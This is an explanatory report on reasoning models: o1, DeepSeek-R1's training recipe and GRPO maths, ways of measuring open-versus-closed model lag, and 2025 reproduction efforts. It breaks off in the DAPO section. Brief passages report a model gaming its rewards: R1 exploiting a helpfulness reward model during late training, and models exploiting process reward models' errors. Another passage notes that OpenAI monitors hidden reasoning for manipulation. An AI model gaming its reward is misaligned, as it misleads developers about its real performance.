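# The pace of reasoning-model releases and how quickly reproductions are overtaken

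## Reasoning models, reproductions and the ways to measure a lag

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. It scored as well as o1-preview or somewhat better, and anyone could download its parameters. Research groups then began reproducing R1, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others kept releasing stronger models every few weeks.

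R1 reached the level of o1-preview after 130 days. By then OpenAI had already surpassed o1-preview with the full o1, released in December. Eleven days after R1, it released o3-mini, which also scored higher than R1. Whether a reproduction arrives while its target still matters depends partly on who is asking. A company that wants to sell the best model gains little by matching last year's, while a researcher who wants to know why long reasoning works may not mind that the target is old. The answer also depends on what counts as a reproduction and how one counts the days.

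### How developers train a reasoning model

A reasoning model is trained so that its normal way of answering is to work at length, with checks and changes of course. Ordinary language models can also write out steps if a user asks. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. An ordinary model tends to answer at once or after a line or two, and a likely wrong answer is 47, which would be correct without the words "but not by both". A reasoning model might first count 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53, then subtract the 6 multiples of 15 that were counted twice, which leaves 47. It might then return to the wording of the question, which excludes those 6 numbers altogether, and correct the count to 53 − 12 = 41. Before answering, it may check the result by adding the 27 multiples of 3 that are not multiples of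 5 to the 14 multiples of 5 that are not multiples of 3, which again gives 41.

All these models start with pretraining, in which developers run a very large amount of text through a neural network and adjust its parameters, also called weights, until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. A pretrained network can plausibly continue a page about multiples of 3 and 5, but nothing in pretraining distinguishes a correct answer from a merely plausible one.

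Fine-tuning on examples comes next. The developer collects questions with worked solutions and trains the model to produce those solutions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to repeat DeepSeek's work, gives the quantity to minimise as −log π(c | q), averaged over all the examples. The question is q, the worked solution including its answer is c, and π(c | q) is the probability the model assigns to that solution. For the problem above, this training makes the text that ends in 41 more probable, piece by piece. It would also make a solution with a mistake more probable, so most people who build such datasets check the solutions first, with a program for maths answers and by running the code for programming tasks.

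Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a way to check the result, not a worked solution. The model makes many attempts, a program compares each final answer with 41, and the training makes the chains that ended in 41 more probable and the others less so. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, without worked examples. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how the training rewarded both correct answers and the right format, with the reasoning set off by markers ahead of the answer. One weakness of checking only the answer is that a chain that reaches 41 through two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward as one with no mistakes. RLVR also works only where a check exists, so in practice it has been used heavily for maths and programming.

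Distillation is fine-tuning a model on worked solutions written by a stronger model. DeepSeek produced about 800,000 examples, apparently with R1, and trained smaller models on them. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek never published that dataset, so several groups made their own by putting questions to R1 and keeping the answers that passed a check. Distillation can give a small model strong reasoning skills. But a group that distils R1 can't start until R1 exists, and its results are better evidence of how well R1's skill transfers than of how DeepSeek produced that skill.

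### What counts as a reproduction

People use the word "reproduction" for achievements of very different difficulty. The easiest is to match another model's scores on the same tests, by whatever means. R1 reproduced OpenAI's early reasoning models in this sense. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to o1's, but equal scores do not show that the two companies trained their models in the same way.

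Repeating a method requires more. A group applies the published description to its own starting model and problems, and looks for the same effect. In R1-Zero's case, the model begins to reflect and try alternative approaches during reinforcement learning, without having been shown examples of either. TinyZero, a project at UC Berkeley, tried to reproduce this cheaply with a light setup. Such an experiment can succeed even when its model, being much smaller, scores far below the original.

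Open-R1, a project of the AI company Hugging Face, was among the more ambitious early efforts to rebuild the whole process from raw data to finished model. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), the project planned to distil R1 into smaller models, repeat the pure reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, and then run the full sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even this full sequence starts from an already pretrained model, so it would not give access to the pretraining text.

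How closely others can reproduce a model depends on what its developer publishes. DeepSeek described its learning algorithm and rule-based rewards but withheld the training data and the settings for both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning. Outsiders could use the published details to test the method and try to match R1's scores, but not to rebuild R1.

This is also why it helps to distinguish open-weight models from fully open ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses the first term for releases whose core parameters the developer makes public. Users can run these models on private machines, fine-tune them or distil them, but what went into them may remain secret, as with R1. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. The European Open Source AI Index, which argues for this stricter standard, uses "false openness" for models that carry an open licence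 while the developer withholds key parts such as the data or the code.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this difference with its *Openness Index Methodology*, which gives a model up to 18 points: 6 for the weights and their licence, 6 for the data, and 6 for the method and the training code. A developer who published the weights on the most generous terms and disclosed nothing else would score 6 of the 18, or 33 on the final scale of 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, which came with detailed technical reports, tools and datasets, scored 67. The same report cites Olmo 3, a reasoning model from the research institute Ai2, as an example of a developer releasing its data, its software and full details of how it trained the model.

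### Scales for comparing models

Judging whether one model has reached another's level requires a scale. A single test stops separating the best models once they get nearly everything right.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many tests, 41 of them in mid-2026, into one number per model. Its maker, the research organisation Epoch AI, set out the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), together with researchers from Google DeepMind. It borrows from the statistics of school exams, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, each test has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the computer looks for the values that best fit all the known results under the formula

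expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of about 145, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. All other scores can shift when new results come in or the method changes. For example, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in the data Epoch AI used for a May 2026 analysis and 152.6 in the data of 1 September.

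The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Version 5.0.1, documented in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has nine evaluations in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science, and a general group that includes factual recall. The firm revises the tests from time to time, so a score can only be interpreted alongside its version number. Raschka (2026), who records the index for a gallery of model designs, stores scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately because a difference between them may come from the tests rather than the models.

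METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures in hours instead. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times, and reads off where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long GPT-5 runs; models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities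 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used harder ones.

### Look-back lag and catch-up time

On any of these scales, a lag is the difference between two dates. The difficulty is choosing the score at which to compare them.

The look-back lag measures how long before an open model's release a closed model first reached its score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines it as D − T, where D is the release date of an open model with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached S or more. Catch-up time instead starts from a score that a closed model has reached and counts the days until an open model reaches it too.

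Both measures give a lag of 130 days at o1-preview's level, which is 135.8 points on the ECI. Closed models first reached that score on 12 September 2024, and R1 was the first open model to reach it, on 20 January 2025. But R1 itself has 139.7 points, and in the scores that Epoch AI published for September 2026, the lag changes a great deal when it is measured a few points higher.

| Level on the ECI | First closed model there | First open model there | Gap |
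|---|---|---|---|
| 135.8 (o1-preview's score) | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| 139.7 (R1's score) | o1, 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 34 days |
| 142.7 (o1's score) | o1, 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 220 days |

By the strict definition, R1's look-back lag is only 34 days, because o1 had passed R1's score the month before. But no open model was as good as o1 until Alibaba released a new version of its Qwen3 model, 220 days after o1 came out. The two lags differ because the frontier moves in jumps. OpenAI went from 136.6 points with o1-mini to 142.7 with o1, and R1 landed in between. Measuring at the open model's score gives the shortest lag among the scores it was the first open model to reach, while measuring at the closed model's score gives the longest lag among the scores that model was the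 first to reach.

Nobody knows the catch-up time for the newest closed models yet. An average over the scores that open models have already matched leaves out the waits that haven't ended, and some of those may turn out to be the longest.

The choice of index can affect the measured lag as much as the definition of lag does. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, came out in December 2024. On version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb puts it 9.8 months behind Claude 3 Opus, the first closed model to reach its level. On the ECI, Claude 3 Opus scores well below DeepSeek-V3, and the first closed models to reach V3's score are o1-preview and o1-mini, which came out about 3.5 months (105 days) before it.

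ECI scores also have a margin of error. Epoch AI gives o1-preview a 90% interval from 132.2 to 139.3 and R1 an interval from 137.3 to 140.8. These overlap, so R1 probably passed o1-preview but may only have matched it. When Epoch AI estimates the lag, it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. The average lag for the first five months of 2026 is four months under that rule, or six if the open model's central score has to be strictly higher.

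## September 2024 to January 2025: from o1 to a published recipe

The 130 days between o1-preview and R1 began with OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a blog post that gave many test scores but very little that would help anyone else build such a model. The one general result it disclosed was that o1's accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI put more computing into reinforcement learning, and also rose as the model spent longer on each question. The charts show computing on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains required multiplying the computing rather than adding a fixed amount each time.

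The test in those charts was AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. With one attempt per question on the 2024 exams, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o answered 9% correctly, o1-preview 45% and o1 74%. o1 reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. The public could use only o1-preview and o1-mini at first, so outsiders couldn't yet try the model with the best scores.

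The same effect appeared in programming. OpenAI gave o1 extra training in programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, which would have won a gold medal. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

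OpenAI said it trained o1 with reinforcement learning and described the training as highly data-efficient. It did not publish the algorithm or the training problems, or explain what earned a reward. It also hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary instead. One reason was safety monitoring. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation, so it could not train the reasoning to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users reasoning without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. A rival could have fine-tuned its own model on o1's full reasoning. Outsiders had only the few complete examples of o1-preview's reasoning that OpenAI published.

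### Guesses about the method

People studied those examples closely. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay published on the Alignment Forum in late 2024, listed four ways OpenAI might have trained o1, drawing on a talk by the researchers Rush and Ritter. All four involve a verifier, a program or model that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct.

OpenAI might have used the verifier as a filter, letting the model make many attempts and fine-tuning it on the successful ones, though the essay described this as probably too wasteful. Or the verifier might have scored unfinished solutions, so that the model was rewarded for good intermediate steps. A model trained to give such scores is called a process reward model, and Rush thought OpenAI had most likely used something of this kind. A more ambitious possibility was search, in which the verifier steers the model while it writes. In Monte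 Carlo tree search, the best-known version, a program explores several continuations of a partial solution, follows some of them to the end, and uses the results to decide which branches to explore further. DeepMind's AlphaGo used this method to play Go. The essay called search the most exciting option but noted that open research had not had much success with it.

The fourth idea was to create examples of self-correction. The writer Gwern suggested taking a wrong solution, inserting "wait, that's wrong" at a random point, and adding further attempts until one was correct. The essay called this unlikely because Noam Brown of OpenAI had described the model as developing such behaviour on its own.

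In the comments, one reader offered a simpler guess, that much of the training used maths, code and standardised test questions whose answers OpenAI could check automatically. This would explain why o1 had improved so much in those subjects and so little in creative writing. The reader pointed out that Nathan Lambert, at Ai2, had trained a model on such rewards and seen it begin to write things like "wait, let me check my work". Another commenter described a set-up in which the model writes until it stops, and a check of the result determines the reward. Someone replied that this was the most straightforward reading of OpenAI's announcement, but doubted that the real set-up was so simple.

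The most systematic reconstruction came from Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory in December. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng et al., 2024) divided the task of reproducing o1 into four parts.

Policy initialisation prepares the model for reinforcement learning. A model's "policy" is the set of probabilities with which it chooses what to write next. Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning provide language and knowledge, and the developer then uses examples or prompts to teach the model to reason more like a human. Zeng and colleagues identified six of these reasoning behaviours in o1's printed chains of thought: analysing the problem, splitting it up, carrying out the parts, proposing alternatives, evaluating the result and correcting mistakes.

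Reward design determines what the training encourages. In the counting problem from the previous section, checking the final answer gives one signal at the end of a long chain of reasoning. A denser reward might score individual steps, giving credit for correctly finding 33 multiples of 3 but none for forgetting to remove the multiples of 15. For tasks with no such check, such as writing stories, the developer can train a reward model on people's preferences.

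Search finds better solutions than the model's first attempt, both when producing training data and when answering users. The researchers treated search as the way to implement o1's thinking, with AlphaGo Zero as the precedent. They also warned that more search when answering users could make results worse, because the reward model would be scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

Learning uses the solutions found by search to update the model. With policy-gradient methods, the model learns from its failures as well as its successes. Behaviour cloning copies only the good solutions, which wastes data but is simpler and needs less memory.

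Other groups had tried a shortcut, imitating o1's style of reasoning by distillation. Zeng and colleagues thought the teacher model's ability limited this approach. If the teacher can't solve a problem, it has no correct solution for the student to copy. The reasoning of o1, the strongest available teacher, was also hidden.

### The first models to follow o1

DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model, R1-Lite, on 20 November 2024. Users could read the model's reasoning, but DeepSeek did not release the weights. About a week later Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Neither company explained how it had trained its model.

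QwQ was already competitive with o1-preview on some maths. In tests that DeepSeek later published, it solved 50% of the AIME 2024 problems, against the 45% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. But it scored only 55% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, against o1-preview's 73%. *o1 a technical primer* cited QwQ and DeepSeek's preview as signs that open developers might already have caught up, but this was true of little beyond some maths.

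OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, according to *Test-time compute*, an online chapter on these models. On 20 December it announced o1's successor, o3, but did not yet release it to the public. By then, no open model had matched even o1, and nobody had published a recipe known to produce a model like it.

### R1-Zero and reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek published its recipe a month later. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek has since expanded the paper, and many of the settings below come from later versions, such as the one Nature published in September 2025.

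Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained network with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at any moment. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to this base model, with a reward of 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 for a wrong one. It told the model to write its reasoning before its answer but gave no advice on how to reason. The reasoning problems included about 26,000 in maths, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

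The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in earlier work. For a question q, the model writes a group of G attempts, o₁ to o_G, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. DeepSeek used groups of 16. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at the counting problem end in the correct answer, 41, while 9 end in 47 and 3 in 53. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

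| Final answer | Number of attempts | Reward | Advantage of each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (correct) | 4 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 |
| 47 | 9 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| 53 | 3 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |

An attempt that ends in 47 gets no credit for correcting one of the two mistakes behind 53. If the problem were easier and 12 of the 16 attempts succeeded, each correct one would have an advantage of only 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, because GRPO gives more weight to each attempt with the rarer outcome. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The separate format reward does not change the advantages if every attempt earns it, because it raises each attempt's reward and the mean by the same amount.

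The training then adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over questions and attempts:

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i,

where ρ_i = π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q).

The ratio ρ_i compares the attempt's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote it, so it starts at 1. If an update makes one of the correct attempts 10% more likely, its term rises from 1.73 to 1.91. Making a wrong attempt 10% less likely also improves its term, from −0.58 to −0.52. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a correct attempt more likely brings no further gain once the ratio reaches the upper limit. For the first round of reinforcement learning on R1, DeepSeek chose a loose limit of ε = 10, which takes effect only when a correct attempt has become more than 11 times as likely.

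The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, π_ref:

D_i = π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q) − log(π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q)) − 1.

The KL penalty is zero when the model being trained and the reference copy assign the same probabilities to outputs. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over a long run.

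GRPO is attractive mainly because it saves computing. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. This prediction is especially hard for a reasoning model, whose later steps may contradict its earlier ones. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When Guo and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a smaller model, PPO did much worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

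R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions and 512 attempts per step. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts. Its answers became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and an intermediate version stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and went back over its steps. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after step 8,000. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the paper describes a jump in both length and accuracy at that point. Some of the late change may therefore come from the higher limit.

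It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was new. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could have strengthened habits that the model already showed occasionally. To test whether text from reasoning models was necessary, DeepSeek repeated the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was released. The resulting model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The method therefore works without text from o1, but the model could still have learned self-correction from human writing.

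Results depended heavily on the starting model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters showed no meaningful improvement on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method began to work well with models of 32 billion parameters or more, though Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialist maths model, seems to have been a partial exception.

### From R1-Zero to R1

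R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of reasoning. The model was also poor at writing and following instructions. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems, again starting from V3-Base.

DeepSeek first collected a few thousand readable examples, which the paper calls cold-start data. R1-Zero produced several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote the rest, using the annotators' versions as examples, and people checked its output. Fine-tuning on this data produced a model the paper calls Dev1.

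DeepSeek then produced Dev2 by running reinforcement learning with GRPO, as for R1-Zero, but with an additional reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. A separate experiment on a small model suggested that this reward slightly lowers coding scores, but DeepSeek kept it to make the output more readable.

The third stage was a much larger round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek had the model from the reinforcement-learning stage attempt many problems and kept only the correct solutions, about 600,000 of them. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set to produce Dev3.

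A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks for reasoning problems with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model had learned to exploit the helpfulness reward. Its reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces programming rating | Following instructions, IF-Eval (%) | Win rate in general chat, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
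|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | 59.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | 74.0 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | 78.1 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The cold-start examples made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at competition maths, and the later stages recovered the loss. The final model scored only about two points higher on AIME than R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, and it scored lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.8%). The extra stages mainly produced a model that people would want to use and that was better at programming.

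Guo and colleagues put the computing cost at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 per hour. More than two-thirds of this went to R1-Zero. The total excludes preliminary experiments on a smaller model. It also excludes the base model, which cost roughly $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so a group without a strong base model could not have repeated the work for $294,000.

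### The distilled models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from the third stage. It did not follow this with reinforcement learning. The smallest model solved 28.9% of the AIME 2024 problems, three times GPT-4o's score, but scored far below GPT-4o on science questions.

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. It reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, about level with QwQ-32B-Preview. The same base model reached 72.6% when fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples. For anyone planning a reproduction with a small model, copying a strong teacher took less compute and gave better results than reinforcement learning alone. All six distilled models scored below R1 on AIME, which fits what Zeng and colleagues had written about the teacher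 limiting the student. But that limit was now much higher, and anyone could read this teacher's reasoning.

### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek described R1's performance on reasoning tasks as comparable to that of the 17 December 2024 version of o1. The scores support this for maths and competitive programming.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths, %) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (maths, %) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
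| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming, %) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, %) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code, %) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, %) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall, %) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 was clearly weaker than o1 on factual recall, and also behind on science and on one of the two tests of practical programming. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from official reports instead of testing both models in the same way. Small differences in the table therefore mean little.

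Some of R1's maths score could also come from test questions in its training data. The base model's data runs to July 2024, after the 2024 AIME took place. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but it acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases. On the 2025 exam, which is a cleaner comparison, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. The scores are still close, consistent with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts R1 between o1-preview and o1.

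### Which guesses survived

The commenters who came closest to DeepSeek's method had proposed ordinary reinforcement learning with a check of the final answer. DeepSeek had tried process rewards and tree search but used neither for R1's reasoning.

Guo and colleagues give three reasons for abandoning process reward models. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because models did not label steps reliably enough and people can't label enough of them. Third, the model in training learns to exploit the reward model's errors, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model. They still found process rewards useful for choosing the best of several finished answers, but not worth the extra computing in large-scale training.

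DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, but there were too many possible texts to search. A chess position allows a limited number of moves, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. When DeepSeek capped the number of continuations at each point, the search tended to get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The search also relied on a second model to estimate how promising each partial solution was, and DeepSeek could not train one good enough for the system to keep improving as AlphaGo had.

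The roadmap of Zeng and colleagues was partly right. Its account of learning was accurate, since GRPO is a policy-gradient method that uses failures as well as successes, and a strong pretrained model was essential. But R1-Zero needed no prior training in human-like reasoning, no dense rewards, and no search beyond making 16 separate attempts. It also began to correct itself without the method Gwern had suggested, which was to splice "wait, that's wrong" into training examples. DeepSeek did use filtering to prepare both sets of fine-tuning data for R1.

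R1 is evidence that a simple method is enough to reach about the same scores as o1. It doesn't show how OpenAI trained o1, which may have involved something more complicated. Guo and colleagues caution that their failures with process rewards and search do not prove that these methods can't work.

### What DeepSeek did not release

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models, along with code for running them, but withheld the training data and training code. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, which announced a reproduction project of the same name about a week after the release, lists the questions this left open: how DeepSeek had selected its reasoning data, which training settings work best for other model families and sizes, and how to balance compute against data.

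The missing data also made it harder to determine where R1's ability came from. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Outsiders could not inspect the 800,000 examples to confirm this.

Later versions of the paper filled in many of the settings and described the data in more detail. The Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, points readers to samples of the data and to prompts used in the reinforcement learning. The January 2026 revision announces the public release of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, but has "xxx" where the address should be.

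## 2025: the reproductions of DeepSeek-R1 and what held up

Very few groups could have reproduced DeepSeek-R1 at its full size of 671 billion parameters. Most groups that tried to reproduce the work in early 2025 repeated one part of the recipe on a much smaller open model, usually from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Some fine-tuned the small model on R1's outputs, while others tried the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero.

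### Fine-tuning on R1's outputs

Anyone with enough chips could run R1 and collect its reasoning, so training a model on that reasoning was the easier way to start. Hugging Face's Open-R1 is the best documented example. According to Kowatek's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025), the project began in late January, aimed to replicate R1 in a few weeks, and could use a research cluster of 768 NVIDIA H100 chips. The first of its three planned steps was to match DeepSeek's distilled models.

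On 10 February, Hugging Face released R1's solutions to about 220,000 maths problems, with two to four solutions per problem. A program had checked most of the answers, and a Llama model had judged about 12% of the samples. Zhang and colleagues report that training on a subset of 94,000 problems worked better than training on all of them, possibly because the rest were easier. In March the project added 100,000 of R1's solutions to competitive programming problems. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these beat R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which shows that a model can outperform the one that generated its training data, at least on a narrow kind of task for which it was specially trained.

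Hugging Face completed the first step on 26 May. Its *OpenR1-Distill-7B* describes a new model built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same network DeepSeek had used. The team adapted the network to handle 32,000 tokens, then trained it on 350,000 checked R1 solutions in maths, coding and science, going through the data five times on eight processors. Hugging Face lists the hardware and settings but no price, and generating the solutions with R1 took further computing. The new model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's model from the same network, tested in the same set-up. It was also slightly ahead on science and programming, but scored lower on the maths test MATH-500, at 89.0% against 93.5%.

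Other groups used between 817 and 1.4 million examples. Zhang and colleagues list two projects, Light-R1 (73.0%) and AM (72.7%), whose 32-billion-parameter models matched the 72.6% DeepSeek had reported on AIME 2024 for its distilled model of the same size. AM also reached 76.5% with a 72-billion-parameter model, not far below R1's 79.8%. LIMO scored 57.1% using only 817 carefully chosen solutions from people and several models.

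OpenThinker-32B beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH-500 with 14% as much data, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*. But Zhang and colleagues relay a warning from the Light-R1 team that some MATH-500 questions had got into several open training sets, including OpenThinker's and Open-R1's, so the MATH-500 result is weak evidence of OpenThinker's success.

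Smaller models seem to need far more training examples. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many of the reproductions under the same conditions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the usual starting model, scored 12.3% on AIME 2024. The version of s1 trained on 1,000 R1 solutions scored 19.0%, and OpenThinker-7B, trained on 114,000, scored 30.5%. DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 52.3%, though it also started from a maths-specialised model.

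### Reinforcement learning on small models

TinyZero was the cheapest of the well-known attempts. The Berkeley group trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and logic puzzles for less than $30 of computing, and the model began to correct itself. DeepSeek had seen no meaningful improvement on AIME when it applied reinforcement learning to small general models, but TinyZero's puzzles were far easier, so the two results are compatible. Logic-RL also used logic puzzles, while SimpleRL-Reason, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used maths problems. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 of them without worked solutions, using PPO instead of GRPO.

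DeepScaleR combined the two approaches by adding reinforcement learning on 40,000 maths problems to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from R1's solutions. Generating long attempts takes much of the computing in this kind of training, so DeepScaleR began with a short length limit and raised it in stages. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 43.1%. The project announced this as "Surpassing O1-preview with a 1.5B model", although OpenAI had reported 45% for o1-preview on the same year's exam. Even if accepted, the claim covers only competition maths.

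### DAPO and the missing details

DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning alone to Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47% on AIME 2024. A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong got only 30% when it applied plain GRPO to the same starting model. The team suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details, and presented its own fixes in *DAPO* (2025).

The team collected 17,000 maths problems and rewrote those whose answers were hard to compare. If an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c, so the final answer was always a whole number. This matters because automatic checkers often reject correct answers in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 in place of 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites tests in which rule-based maths checkers missed 7% to 14%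 of correct answers on average.

The team then changed the training itself, adding one fix at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore attempts cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalise attempts gradually as they near the length limit | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + replace questions on which all attempts succeed or all fail | 50 |

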